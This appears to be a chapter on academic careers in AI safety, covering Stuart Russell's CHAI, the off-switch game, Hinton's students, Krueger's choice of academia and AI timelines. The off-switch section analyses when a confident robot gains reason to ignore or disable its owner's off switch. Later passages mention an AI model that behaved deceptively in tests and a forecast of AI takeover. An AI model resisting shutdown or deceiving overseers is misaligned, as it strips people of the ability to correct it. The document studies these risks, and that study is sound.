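Russell founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at Berkeley in 2016 with a five-year grant of $5,555,550 from Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy (2016) wanted an academic centre because it would help researchers learn about AI safety and perhaps move into it, and because a well-funded centre at a major university would help to establish the subject as part of mainstream AI. Its staff also thought that successful attempts to build a field very often included new academic centres. Russell already had about $2.1 million from other sources, $1.5 million of it spread over ten years, but he had committed most of the total or soon would.

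Russell estimated that the centre could spend up to $2 million in its first year and eventually about $7 million a year. Open Philanthropy saw a 50% chance that within two years it would be spending at least $2 million annually and have a reasonably good reputation. Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible AI (2019)* (2019) records another $200,000 for students and postdocs, and Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (2021)* (2021) records a renewal of $11,955,246 over five years. The three grants total $17.7 million over about ten years, or about $1.8 million a year. That is close to Russell's estimate for the first year and about a quarter of the $7 million a year he thought the centre could eventually spend.

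The centre's main research idea, which later went into the textbook, is that a machine should pursue what people want without assuming that it knows what that is, and should treat their behaviour as evidence of it.

### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) applied this idea to the question of when a machine has a reason to let people switch it off. Dylan Hadfield-Menell was then Russell's doctoral student. An intelligent machine with a fixed goal, such as fetching coffee, has some reason to disable its off switch even if it has no survival instinct, because it can't achieve the goal once it is off.

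In the game, a robot is considering an action. It can act at once without consulting its owner, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait for the owner to either let it go ahead or switch it off. The robot aims to do what is best for the owner but is unsure what that is.

Suppose the robot is considering cutting down an old tree in the garden. It estimates a 60% chance that the owner wants the tree gone, which would make cutting it down worth +10 to her, and a 40% chance that she loves the tree, which would make cutting it down worth −10.

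- Cutting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average.
- Switching itself off is worth 0.
- Waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, because the owner allows the cutting if she wants it and presses the switch if she doesn't.

So the robot does best to leave the switch alone. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that this holds in general if the owner always decides correctly and the robot gives some probability to the action being good and some to its being bad. Their proof is a version of an old result in decision theory, that free information never has negative value, with the owner's decision as the information.

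The next table repeats the calculation for a more confident robot, and for an owner who makes the wrong decision one time in ten.

| Robot's probability that the owner wants the tree cut | Cut at once | Wait, if the owner never errs | Wait, if she errs one time in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 5 |
| 90% | 8 | 9 | 8 |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 | 8.9 |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 9 |

If the owner is infallible, waiting is never worse, though its advantage shrinks to nothing as the robot becomes certain. If she is fallible, a robot that is 90% certain does equally well either way, and one that is 99% certain does better to ignore her. When the stakes are as even as these, the robot waits only if the owner is less likely to be wrong than it is. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a more realistic owner, who makes most of her mistakes when little is at stake. They give the example of a self-driving car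 that is taking a toddler to preschool alone and should not give the child an off switch.

Uncertainty alone isn't enough, either. If the robot thinks the action is worth either 5 or 15, the owner would approve in both cases, so the robot gains nothing by waiting. In the textbook, Russell and Norvig summarise the result as a positive incentive to permit shutdown "if and only if" the machine is uncertain about the human objective, which is simpler than the theorem because it leaves out cases like this one.

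The result is also least reassuring for very capable robots, where people most need reassurance. A robot that keeps learning about its owner becomes more confident, and one much cleverer than its owner will reasonably put her error rate above its own. Both give it less reason to let her switch it off. People around MIRI call this the problem of fully updated deference. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017), which grew out of a workshop by one of MIRI's volunteer MIRIx groups, covers every possible belief and every pattern of human error, and shows that the robot's choice depends on just five statistics. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) covers the case in which the two players see different things. An owner who lacks some of the robot's information will sometimes press the switch wrongly however rational she is, which has much the same effect as a higher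 error rate.

Nobody can install this safeguard in a current chatbot, because a large language model contains no explicit list of probabilities about what its users want. Russell still thinks the approach is right. He told ERR that companies train chatbots to please the user, and that a system that was always slightly unsure of its objective would be less likely to flatter. The game is more practical than logical induction for bringing people into the field, because an undergraduate can follow it in an afternoon and the textbook gives many of them the chance to learn it.

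### Where the graduates went

CHAI's *Our People* lists fifteen former doctoral students, a sixteenth (Scott Emmons) among the affiliates, and three former postdocs and research fellows. Some of the entries are old, so the counts are approximate.

| Destination | Former doctoral students | Former postdocs and fellows |
|---|---|---|
| Professorships | 3 | 2 |
| Google DeepMind, OpenAI or Meta | 6 | 1 |
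| Non-profits | 5 | 0 |
| Other companies | 2 | 0 |

The three doctoral graduates who became professors are Hadfield-Menell at MIT, Dorsa Sadigh at Stanford and Jaime Fisac at Princeton. The non-profit group includes Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and Adam Gleave, who founded the research organisation FAR AI. Lawrence Chan went to METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities. CHAI (2021) announced five departures at once, with a similar mix: two people became professors, one joined Google, one joined a self-driving car company and one went to do a master's degree.

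About nine of the sixteen doctoral graduates now work mainly on AI safety. Some of the others study safe robots or the effects of social media, and some do work with no obvious connection to unfriendly AI. Russell was a supervisor of six of the sixteen, according to CHAI's biographies, and of Gleave, according to the Foresight Institute. Others worked mainly with colleagues such as the psychologist Tom Griffiths.

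Some of these graduates have begun to train others. Stephen Casper, who had worked with CHAI, later did a doctorate under Hadfield-Menell, according to ERA's *2024 Mentors* (2024). Erdem Biyik did his doctorate under Sadigh, was a postdoc with Russell and Anca Dragan at Berkeley, and then became a professor at the University of Southern California. Julian Yocum moved from Hadfield-Menell's supervision at MIT to a doctorate at Berkeley. The simple model ignores this compounding, so it understates supervisors' influence, but only over a long horizon.

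### Who would have come anyway

Supervisors can affect what their students go on to do, as Geoffrey Hinton did, but people who already worry about AI also seek out a centre like CHAI. Rohin Shah, now on DeepMind's safety team, started his doctorate on program synthesis, the automatic writing of software, and joined CHAI in his fourth year because he had become convinced that safe AI mattered. In 2016 Daniel Filan was working with collaborators outside Berkeley on whether an advanced AI would rewrite its own goals. Steven Wang, a research engineer, became interested through the 80,000 Hours career guide. The clearest example of a change of direction is Hadfield-Menell, who began at Berkeley in 2013, three years before the centre opened, and whose work turned towards safety while he was there, according to CHAI's biography of him.

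For most of the others, the biographies don't show whether they would have gone into AI safety without the centre. If half of the nine would have, the centre produced four or five extra researchers in its first eight or nine years, about one every two years. That is the rate assumed for one professor in the simple model, but CHAI had four Berkeley professors at the start and a great deal of money. Divided among the four, it is one extra researcher each every eight years. This estimate leaves out the current doctoral students, of whom the centre lists at least nineteen, and the benefit of giving people like Shah and Filan somewhere to do the work properly. One can also credit the whole total to Russell, since there would have been no centre without him. Open Philanthropy said that it knew of no comparably senior mainstream academic so focused on the risk.

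### Witness and adviser

Russell began to ask his colleagues publicly what would happen if their field succeeded. In 2013 he organised a panel at IJCAI, one of the main AI conferences, and raised the question in his slides, *The Future of AI*. In 2023 he signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in the most advanced AI research, and the Center for AI Safety's short statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. According to the author note to *Human Compatible*, his book for general readers, he has advised Downing Street and the United Nations. NDTV India's *NDTV AI Summit* (2026) introduces him as president of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI.

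Elon Musk's suit against OpenAI in the spring of 2026 was a harder test of Russell's authority. Musk accused the company of betraying its founding promise to remain a non-profit, and AP's *Worries about AI’s risks to humanity loom over the trial* (2026) reports that his lawyers called Russell as an expert witness at $5,000 an hour. OpenAI asked the judge to exclude him. Its motion, quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI calls Stuart Russell a "doomer" in court*, called his views "dystopian" and "alarmist", although OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had signed the same extinction statement. Russell's chair got him into the witness box, where the judge let him testify about discrimination, lost jobs and the race between companies. But she granted OpenAI's request to keep extinction, the danger he cares most about, out of his evidence, according to Punto Informatico's *L'unico esperto AI di Musk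 al processo avverte sui pericoli dell'AGI*. In cross-examination, OpenAI's lawyers established that he had not assessed the company's own structure or safety rules. The jury rejected the suit (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*).

He had more freedom with journalists and at summits, where his standing helps. NDTV introduced him by the number of universities that teach from his book. Hindustan Times' *AI pioneer Stuart Russell warns of $3 trillion AI bubble* called it the standard university textbook but got its title wrong. But reporters may not check an eminent professor's sums. In February 2026, Mint's *AI pioneer Stuart Russell warns of catastrophic risks at New Delhi summit* reported him comparing AI with nuclear power stations, which must keep the risk of failure below one in ten million a year. He said engineers at AI companies had told him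 that the risk of catastrophe from their work was 60 or 70%, so the industry was "off by a factor of 10 to 50 million". That can't be right, because 70% is seven million times one in ten million, and even certainty would be only ten million times. The gap is enormous either way, but Mint put the wrong figure in its headline.

His forecasts have not always been good, either. He told Hindustan Times that month that he had never really believed more data and computing power would lead to human-level intelligence. By the end of the year, he said in NDTV's *Can AI Destroy Humanity?* that AI systems were already better mathematicians than all the professors.

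His advice on policy has been more consistent. When Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed in 2026 that companies should slow down, Russell compared this to driving towards a cliff at 40 miles an hour instead of 60. He wanted governments to require proof of safety before release, as they do for aircraft and medicines, and he thought Amodei was really asking for the same thing. He welcomed Altman's and Musk's agreement, and was disappointed that President Trump called the risk a hoax. When OpenAI scrapped a model that had behaved deceptively in tests, he said "I think it's about time", according to The Information's *Aligning AI With Human Goals Might Be Impossible*.

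Russell's influence may not depend much on being a professor, since Amodei and Altman have no university chairs and politicians listen to them at least as closely. When NDTV asked him whether to believe the warnings about AI, Russell pointed to more than a thousand researchers at frontier companies who had signed a letter about the danger. He can offer long experience of the subject and a career outside the companies. His strongest argument for believing people who warn about AI is that many of them had nothing to gain. In 1951, before there was an AI industry to profit from, Alan Turing already expected machines to take control. A professor can make that argument more easily than a chief executive, though Russell's fee of $5,000 an hour makes it harder for him.

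### A career open to very few

Russell's example is a poor guide for a student choosing between a university career and direct work. His textbook was a success long before he used it to warn anyone, and a subject has room for only one or two standard textbooks. He founded CHAI thirty years after his doctorate. Someone who starts a five-year doctorate in 2026 and then takes another thirty years to open a research centre would do so in 2061, more than two decades after Ord's median date for AI able to take over the world.

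Russell's example is more useful to people who want to persuade professors. In 2009, two established academics chose to summarise Yudkowsky's ideas in a textbook that 1,200 universities would soon be using, although he had no university post. Getting one such person to take the problem seriously may well do more than starting an academic career, and takes far less time. But few people have Russell's standing, and outsiders can't know in advance which of them will listen.

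Even an ordinary professorship is hard to get. Only three of CHAI's sixteen doctoral graduates hold one, although they came from one of the best AI departments in the world. Some of the others probably preferred to work at a company or a non-profit.

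## Geoffrey Hinton's students and what supervisors pass on

Geoffrey Hinton had trained nearly all of his students before he began to worry about unfriendly AI, whereas Stuart Russell worried about it while he was still training his. Hinton, a computer scientist who moved to the University of Toronto in 1987, spent his career on neural networks, programs that learn from examples by adjusting the strengths of many connections between simple units. For decades most AI researchers expected little of them, but nearly every leading AI system now uses them, usually with many layers, an approach known as deep learning. Few university teachers, if any, have had a more visible effect on AI, so his students are a good place to look for what a supervisor can pass on.

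### The Toronto group

*Geoffrey Hinton's former PhD students*, from the University of Toronto, lists 38 people who finished a doctorate with him between 1987 and 2016, eight of them with a second supervisor. The first few were at Carnegie Mellon University, where he taught before Toronto. He averaged about five PhD graduates every four years, more than most professors, not counting his master's students and postdocs. The table shows where some of the 38 went.

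| Student | Doctorate | Later career |
|---|---|---|
| Radford Neal | 1994 | Professor of statistics and computer science at Toronto |
| Richard Zemel | 1994 | Professor at Toronto, then at Columbia |
| Brendan Frey | 1997 | Founder of Deep Genomics, which uses deep learning to study genetic mutations |
| Yee Whye Teh | 2003 | Professor of statistical machine learning at Oxford |
| Ruslan Salakhutdinov | 2009 | Professor at Carnegie Mellon, and director of AI research at Apple |
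| Ilya Sutskever | 2012 | Google, then co-founder of OpenAI and of Safe Superintelligence |
| Vlad Mnih | 2013 | DeepMind |

In 2012 Sutskever and another graduate student, Alex Krizhevsky, built a network with Hinton that recognised objects in photographs much more accurately than its rivals in an annual contest. They trained it on two graphics cards made for video games. The result persuaded much of the field to switch to neural networks. The three founded a company, and Google bought it within months for $44 million. Sutskever spent three years at Google before leaving to help start OpenAI, according to the University of Toronto's *Six degrees of separation*. Yann LeCun, who had been a postdoc with Hinton in the 1980s, ran AI research at Facebook.

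Hinton's influence has reached a second generation of students. Salakhutdinov's student Yang Zhilin founded Moonshot AI, one of the leading Chinese AI companies. According to Toronto Life's *Rage Against the Machine*, Hinton has contributed, directly or through his students and colleagues, to nearly every major breakthrough in deep learning. Some of his students went into statistics or medicine, but those who changed AI most did so by making it more capable.

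### Skills, contacts and opinions

Hinton's students clearly learned a difficult technique from him, and some also gained contacts, since Google hired Krizhevsky and Sutskever together with him. He also passed on his belief in neural networks when they were still unfashionable. In 2004 Salakhutdinov was thinking of giving up AI, but he changed his mind after Hinton invited him to join a project on a new way of training them. The invitation clearly changed Salakhutdinov's career, and he became another leading capabilities researcher.

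Hinton could not have passed on a worry about unfriendly AI to his 38 students, because he did not yet have one when the last of them finished in 2016. He used to think that AI with general human abilities was 30 to 50 years away, or more. In Digital Watch's *Keynote interview with Geoffrey Hinton (remote) and Nicholas Thompson (in-person)*, he said that he became acutely aware of the existential threat at the beginning of 2023. He left Google that spring, partly because he was 75 and partly so that he could talk about the danger.

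Sutskever seems to have come to work on safety before his teacher did. He helped to found OpenAI in 2015 as a non-profit that aimed to build "safe AI". When a student later asked Hinton for advice, he answered "Work on AI safety", according to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Geoffrey Hinton fields questions from scholars, students during academic talk*. He gave Sutskever as an example, along with Roger Grosse and David Duvenaud, two younger professors in his own department. Grosse was also one of the people who had encouraged Hinton to go public, so in Toronto some of the concern about risk passed from younger colleagues to Hinton.

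Students don't have to share a supervisor's opinions either. Harry Lambert reported in a New Statesman profile of Hinton that LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award (computer science's highest honour) with Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, expects AI to bring positive change. Bengio, who was never Hinton's student, shares Hinton's fears about AI. As a student, Hinton worked on neural networks even though his supervisor preferred symbolic AI, which represents knowledge as explicit rules.

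Hinton did pass on his belief in neural networks, which came with a research programme. A student who shared it could build a network and see whether it worked. But until recently, few supervisors could have told a student who believed that AI may end the human race what to do about it.

### What students lose when a professor goes

Good students look for good supervisors, so the success of Hinton's students does not show how much he contributed to it. Measuring a supervisor's effect requires cases where professors die or leave for reasons unrelated to their students.

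*Quality Matters* (Waldinger, 2010) studies the dismissal of mathematics professors in Nazi Germany. In April 1933 the new Nazi government passed a law expelling Jews and the "politically unreliable" from the civil service, to which most German professors belonged. By the end of 1934, 41 of the country's 224 mathematics professors had lost their posts. This 18% had written 47% of the professors' work, weighted by citations. Göttingen lost ten of its seventeen mathematicians and Berlin five of its thirteen, while Hamburg and Munich lost none.

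Waldinger followed the careers of all 690 people who took a mathematics doctorate in Germany between 1923 and 1938. He compared the change in students' results at departments that lost professors with the change at departments that did not. All the students lived under the same government, so a difference between the two groups should come from the missing professors. The next table shows the effect of a department's professors being one standard deviation better, roughly the gap between an average department and a good one.

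| Outcome | Average for all students | Effect of a department one standard deviation better |
|---|---|---|
| Published the dissertation in a top journal | 24% | +13 percentage points |
| Became a full professor | 19% | +10 percentage points |
| Other researchers ever cited their work | 30% | +16 percentage points |
| Citations over a lifetime | 11.2 | +6.3 |

Each effect is very large, at a little more than half the average. Students whose supervisors had been highly cited suffered most, according to Times Higher Education's *A lesson from history* (2010).

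These figures measure students' success in a subject they had already chosen. They are good evidence that an excellent supervisor of AI safety research would train better safety researchers than a mediocre one. Waldinger has no data on whether the supervisor would bring anyone into the field.

Gofman and Jin (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence, Education, and Entrepreneurship*, studied professors who left by choice. From LinkedIn profiles and other records, they identified 211 AI professors at North American universities who joined or started a company between 2004 and 2018, 70 of whom kept a university post. They then counted the AI companies founded by people who had graduated from 84 universities between 2010 and 2018, a sample of 504 founders and 432 companies. They compared each university with itself in other years and adjusted for the general growth of the industry.

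Where more tenured professors had left, fewer graduates started AI companies. Gofman and Jin calculate that a one-standard-deviation increase in departures, or about 2% of a university's AI professors leaving in each of the six years before a student graduated, was associated with about 5% fewer founders. But their formula uses the logarithm of one plus the number of founders, so the same result means a fall of about 13% at the average university, which produced only two AI founders every three years. Companies founded by graduates of the affected universities also raised about 20% ($1.66 million) less early funding.

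Three details suggest that the students had lost knowledge. Departures four to six years before graduation, when most of the affected students had not yet arrived, did the most damage, so students who overlapped with a professor seem to have learned something before the professor left. The losses were also greatest when the professor worked on deep learning, which was then new and hard to learn elsewhere. Finally, the losses affected people with master's degrees and doctorates, with no clear effect on those who had only a bachelor's degree. Gofman and Jin also tracked 424 holders of prestigious doctoral fellowships to check whether the best students had simply gone to other universities, and found no sign that they had.

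The departures had no effect on the number of graduates who founded other kinds of information technology company. If AI professors had been passing on a general taste for business, those companies should have become rarer too. The professors apparently passed on their subject and little else. That is discouraging for anyone who hopes to pass on a concern about risk, but more encouraging for a professor whose subject is AI safety.

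### Do attitudes rub off?

A study of biomedical scientists tests more closely whether advisers pass on attitudes. Pierre Azoulay, Christopher Liu and Toby Stuart (American Journal of Sociology, 2017) followed young scientists from their training into their later careers to see whether those whose advisers had taken out patents were more likely to do so themselves. Young scientists tend to choose an adviser for a few reasons, such as the research topic, rather than for the adviser's other attitudes. After allowing for the ways in which like-minded people might still have found each other, the researchers concluded that advisers did pass on their attitude to commercial science.

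The evidence on patenting is the best analogy for a mathematician who happens to worry about AI and whose students came for the mathematics. It suggests that students can pick up an attitude they weren't looking for. But a young scientist can watch an adviser patent and then copy it, and patenting may pay well. Worrying about AI is harder to copy, and acting on the worry may mean turning down a very large salary. An adviser who does safety research in front of the students would probably influence them more than one who brings up safety at lunch. By the same reasoning, students of a professor who moves to an AI company will learn that this is what successful people do.

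Waldinger's companion study, *Peer Effects in Science*, used the same dismissals to examine the professors themselves. Losing good colleagues in their own department did not make them less productive, but the quality of their co-authors mattered a great deal. He concluded that the local department matters much more to young researchers who do not yet have a professional network outside their university. If opinions spread the way productivity does, which nobody has shown, a worried professor would influence students and co-authors more than colleagues in the same department. Grosse and Hinton, who worked in the same department, are an exception.

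### When good teaching raises the risk

These results weaken the claim that a professor can reduce the risk by influencing future researchers. There is strong evidence that teachers improve their students' abilities, but little evidence that they change their students' aims. If a professor makes students much better at AI without changing their aims, better researchers go wherever they were already going, which for most new AI PhDs in North America is a company. Even a professor who is deeply worried about unfriendly AI may therefore make it come sooner.

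How much harm this does depends on the student, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 1,000 people work on AI safety and 50,000 on making AI more capable, and that the 50,000 together move the field forward by one year every year. An average capabilities researcher who works for ten years then brings dangerous AI closer by 10/50,000 of a year, or a little under two hours. Each of the 1,000 safety researchers loses that time, which adds up to 0.2 person-years. Someone who spends the same ten years on safety contributes 10 person-years, enough to offset fifty average capabilities researchers.

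That is much milder than the assumption in the first section, where each year of capabilities research cancelled a year of safety work. But an exceptional student whose discoveries bring dangerous AI closer by a week takes away about 19 person-years from the 1,000 safety researchers. The professor in the simple model, who converts one person every two years, supplies only 12 over twelve years. If Hinton and his students brought dangerous AI closer by a year, it would take about eighty such professors to make up the loss.

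The calculation ignores that faster progress also helps safety researchers, who learn a good deal from studying capable models. Even so, nearly all the harm comes from a handful of students. Teachers can't reliably identify these students in advance, and the students tend to go to the best teachers. A machine learning lecturer at an ordinary university therefore has little to feel guilty about, but Hinton had much more reason to ask whether his teaching did harm.

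Supervisors who teach only safety can still pass on techniques that help companies deploy AI, as happened with reinforcement learning from human feedback. When Hinton introduced its co-inventor Paul Christiano to reporters in October 2026, he said the technique had made it possible to release chatbots to the public and had given OpenAI a huge advantage over Google, according to BetaKit's *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI's "dangerous moment"*.

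### Would someone else have trained them?

When Hinton left Google, he told the New York Times that he consoled himself with "the normal excuse" that "If I hadn't done it, somebody else would have", as Fortune (2023) reported. He doesn't seem to think much of this reply, and he said in the same interview that a part of him regretted his life's work.

Hinton's excuse is better than he makes it sound. LeCun had built neural networks that read cheques for banks long before 2012, and Jürgen Schmidhuber's group in Switzerland had already won image-recognition contests with networks trained on graphics cards. Students as able as Sutskever would have found a supervisor somewhere. Faster chips and larger datasets were coming regardless of what happened in Toronto.

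However, the evidence from the German mathematicians shows that supervisors are not interchangeable, at least for a decade or so. Few professors in the early 2000s could have taught a student to train a deep network, and without one of them, Salakhutdinov might have left the field. Even if somebody else would have made the same discovery later, making it three years earlier matters. By the figures above, even a delay of a few weeks would be worth more than most careers in AI safety.

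The excuse is therefore stronger when more people teach the same thing. Hinton was hard to replace in 2004. A new professor of deep learning in 2026 would be one of many, and would probably do little harm. Supervisors of safety research are still scarce, so a student who can't find one may well do something else.

### The Hinton Lectures

Hinton's influence on the debate about risk has come late and mostly outside the classroom. In 2024 he co-founded the Hinton Lectures, a series of public talks, with the Global Risk Institute, a Canadian body that studies risks to the financial system. AI Safety Foundation's *The Hinton Lectures Return* (2025) describes their purpose as explaining AI to the public. Owain Evans, an alignment researcher, gave the 2025 lectures. Christiano, who helped run the SPARC summer camp as a doctoral student and now sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, gave the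 November 2026 lectures.

Hinton introduced Christiano on 9 November by admitting that he had spent most of his career trying to make neural networks more intelligent. He said the trouble was that "being intelligent and wanting what we want are two very different things", according to Freedom Bunker's *That's Terrifying* (2026).

Christiano then told the audience that there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years, meaning that AI systems with their own goals would decide what happens on Earth and nobody could stop them. 80,000 Hours published the transcript as *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026). He said he had no model for calculating a probability, and that any number was a subjective opinion. His own estimate was something like a coin flip if companies built AI as fast and as easily as they could, though he hoped the real figure would be much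 lower. In September he had put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control at 15% over three years, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Le « parrain » de l'intelligence artificielle met en garde contre un risque* (2026).

Two days after the first lecture, Hinton said he had been frightening people by telling them that AI might become cleverer than humans within ten years. Now he was hearing from Christiano that it might happen in the next 18 months, which he called terrifying. He planned to tell the heads of the 27 EU countries, whom he was due to address in Dublin that Friday.

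Because Hinton believed it, an estimate from a researcher thirty or forty years younger was on its way to 27 governments within a week. None of his 38 doctoral students spread a message about risk nearly as fast. But Freedom Bunker also reports that the leaders had come mostly to discuss catching up with the United States and China, and that Jensen Huang, the former head of the chip company Nvidia, had dismissed Hinton's 10% estimate of the danger as "not grounded on science". Hinton was also invited because he and his students had advanced AI's abilities, and that is a serious drawback of gaining the authority to warn about AI this way.

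Christiano's three years leave very little time for supervision. A student who began a doctorate in Toronto the week of the lectures would still need another one to three years to finish when those three years ended.

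## David Krueger's choice of a university over an AI company

David Krueger chose a university career when he thought there was still time for it to make a difference. In 2021 he had just got a tenure-track post at Cambridge, and in *AI x-risk reduction* ("x-risk" means existential risk) he explained why he preferred it to a job at an AI company. His is the fullest modern case for the academic route. He returned to the question a year into the job, and some of his reasons can be checked against his career since then.

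### Arguing with the professor

In *Diary of a doomer*, Krueger writes that he came into AI through Hinton's online course on neural networks, which he watched late in 2012. He had thought that AI with human abilities was probably a century away, but the course made a couple of decades seem more likely, and within an afternoon he decided to join a deep learning group. As far as he knows, he was the second person to enter the field largely because of the risk of human extinction.

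Krueger began a master's degree at the University of Montreal in 2013, with Yoshua Bengio as one of his supervisors. He thought the experts might have good reasons not to worry, might be looking forward to machines replacing humanity, or might never have really thought about it. He found that most of them had not. When a labmate asked over drinks what would happen after superhuman AI, Krueger said it would "eat the earth", and everyone looked at him as if he were crazy.

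Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* then brought the subject into the newspapers. Bengio dismissed the worry on the radio and sent his research group the recording. Krueger answered by email, and the thread ran to 66 replies, 21 from Krueger and 11 from Bengio. Bengio thought people had read too much science fiction. In person, he argued that whales have bigger brains than humans but aren't superintelligent.

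Bengio now campaigns on the risk himself. The emails may not be why, since he changed his mind publicly about eight years later, after ChatGPT came out. According to openparliament.ca's *Evidence of meeting #25 for Access to Information, Privacy and Ethics*, Krueger told Canadian MPs in early 2026 that extinction had been a taboo topic for most of his time in AI, and that researchers feared talking about it would hurt their careers.

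### Ten researchers or three

In 2021 Krueger thought the usual arguments for working in industry were good but far from definitive. Companies have more resources and require less work besides research. Most people also expected a company to be the first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly whatever people can do, and an employee might influence how the company built and used it.

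Krueger's main argument for choosing a university was that a professor could produce more new researchers than someone in industry. He estimated about ten in five years for a professor and about three for someone in industry, and he expected the difference to compound. If every new researcher trained others at the same rate, one professor would lead to a total of 11 researchers after five years and 121 after ten, including the professor. Someone in industry would lead to 4 and 16, counted the same way.

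But most graduates do not become professors. If three in sixteen do, as at Russell's centre in Berkeley, and the rest train people at the industry rate, the professor's total after ten years is about 64 and the industry researcher's about 20. The professor's lead shrinks from nearly 8:1 to about 3:1, and even this assumes that people can take on students the day they finish their own training.

The figure of ten is also optimistic for a new professor. After he arrived, Krueger found that Cambridge limited him to eight doctoral students at once, though there were ways around the rule. If each student takes four years, a full group of eight produces two graduates a year, or ten in five years, as he had estimated. But a new professor starts with no students, so if two join each year, only four will have finished by the end of the fifth year.

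The *Alignment Newsletter*, a digest of safety research, doubted that mentoring was the best way to make the field grow. It argued that students can get mentoring from any ordinary doctoral programme, so good research that opens up new questions may attract more people.

Krueger's other reasons were partly personal. He did not much like coding and was not a theoretician. He was an extrovert with far more ideas than he could pursue alone. He liked managing people, writing and giving talks, and he did not want a boss. A mathematician who is happiest proving theorems alone could consider the same factors and reach the opposite conclusion.

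He also thought a professor was in a better position to speak out. A faculty post at a top university has higher status than a research job at a company, and many academics suspect employees of big technology companies of having sold out. Companies don't support many forms of outspoken advocacy and are unlikely to back rules that threaten their business. Krueger thought radical political measures were probably necessary. The newsletter writer was unsure whether they were, but found the argument about speaking out the most persuasive.

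Krueger thought the choice came down to three questions:

- How long will it be until AI becomes dangerously powerful?
- Does the work of a professor suit the person?
- Will most of the person's impact come from research they do or lead themselves, or from their influence on students, colleagues and decision-makers?

He favoured influence for most people, but made an exception for anyone who had a clear research agenda, a model of how it would substantially reduce the risk, and good reason to think the agenda would progress much less without them. He did not think he qualified, because all the technical research he could imagine doing seemed to have a fairly marginal impact. This belief fits poorly with his hope of training ten researchers, who would presumably do much the same kind of technical research.

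A reader asked Krueger whether he would have taken the same job at the "University of Nowhere". He replied that his cut-off was somewhere between the top 50 and the top 100 universities, and that he had been willing to move anywhere in the world. If no top-100 university had wanted him, he would definitely have reconsidered academia. That seems sensible, since most people at frontier labs come from a small number of universities.

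Another reader pointed out that tenure-track posts at the top 20 universities are much harder to get than research jobs at companies. A third thought the risk was smaller than it looked, because someone who fails to get a professorship can still become a research scientist after losing perhaps two years to temporary academic jobs. A student choosing today has to weigh these odds, which Krueger did not have to do because he already had his offer.

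### What a decade's delay costs

In 2021 Krueger thought academia started to look like "a clear win" if dangerous AI was more than five to ten years away, counting from the start of a tenure-track job. He agreed with a reader who suggested ten to fifteen years for someone about to start a doctorate.

In September 2022 he added that, when planning, people should consider in which scenarios an extra person can change the outcome, as well as which date seems most likely. If AI comes very soon, he wrote, it is plausible that "we are just screwed", whereas with more time the problem may be easier to solve. Because so many people were already planning for an early date, the early scenarios might be less neglected than they seemed.

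One reader argued that this kind of reasoning favours the early scenarios. Nobody knows how much work alignment needs, so suppose it is as likely to take between 1,000 and 10,000 person-years as between 10,000 and 100,000. Then a 1% increase in the total work done before the deadline always adds the same small amount to the chance of success. One person is 1% of a field of a hundred people but 0.01% of a field of ten thousand, and so does a hundred times as much good in the smaller field. If AI comes soon, the field will still be small.

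The reader thought that, at the rate the field was growing, people might put in almost a thousand times as much work over twenty years as over five, which implies a hundredfold increase per decade. The reader used a lower figure, estimating that the field's growth made work aimed at later scenarios 20 times less valuable for each decade. The problem's becoming more tractable made that work twice as valuable, which left a tenfold penalty per decade. Someone else agreed with the reasoning but guessed that the penalty was three- to fivefold.

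These guesses determine whether a direct researcher does better than the professor in the simple model, who converts one student every two years. The table repeats the earlier calculation for equally likely horizons of seven and twenty years and applies each penalty to the work done in the twenty-year case.

| Penalty per decade | Average person-years from the professor's converts | Average person-years from one direct researcher |
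|---|---|---|
| None | 28.6 | 13.5 |
| Threefold | 7.2 | 5.9 |
| Fivefold | 4.0 | 4.7 |
| Tenfold | 1.9 | 4.0 |

The two careers tie at a penalty of about fourfold, which is inside the readers' range. Krueger might object that he expected to train ten people in five years, four times the rate in the table. At that rate a professor supplies 7.6 person-years even with a tenfold penalty. A researcher in industry who also trains three people every five years supplies 6.3. However, if half of all these trainees would have gone into safety work anyway, the professor's figure falls to 3.8 and the industry researcher's to 5.1. (None of this counts the professor's own papers.)

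Krueger's best reply is that extra work is useless in a short scenario if nobody can solve the problem that fast, however many people try. The reader had anticipated this reply, and thought that it required either knowing almost exactly how much work alignment needs or putting the chance of success far below 1%. By 2026 Krueger had moved some way toward this view. He told Mattila, in *Preventing Apocalypse or a Political Power Grab?*, that the technical problems of controlling AI could well take decades to solve, and might be effectively unsolvable for the kind of systems companies now build.

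Forecasts of when powerful AI will arrive still differ by more than twenty years, partly because forecasters are predicting different kinds of AI. On 25 November 2026, Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, gave a provisional 65% chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028, according to Digg. He means, roughly, an AI that can do the kinds of thinking an ordinary person can. That spring, the Forecasting Research Institute had asked a panel about a more demanding kind of AI, one that beats even very good professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster (someone with an outstanding record at prediction) said 2047, assuming it happens this century.

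By Krueger's rule, someone who starts a doctorate in 2026 should hope that dangerous AI arrives no earlier than 2036 to 2041. The panel's dates are comfortably later than that, but Legg's Minimal AGI would probably arrive during the student's second year. Neither is quite a forecast of when human work will stop mattering. Human work might still matter for some years after Minimal AGI, and it might stop mattering well before AI outdoes the best lawyers and accountants, if AI research is one of the first jobs to be automated.

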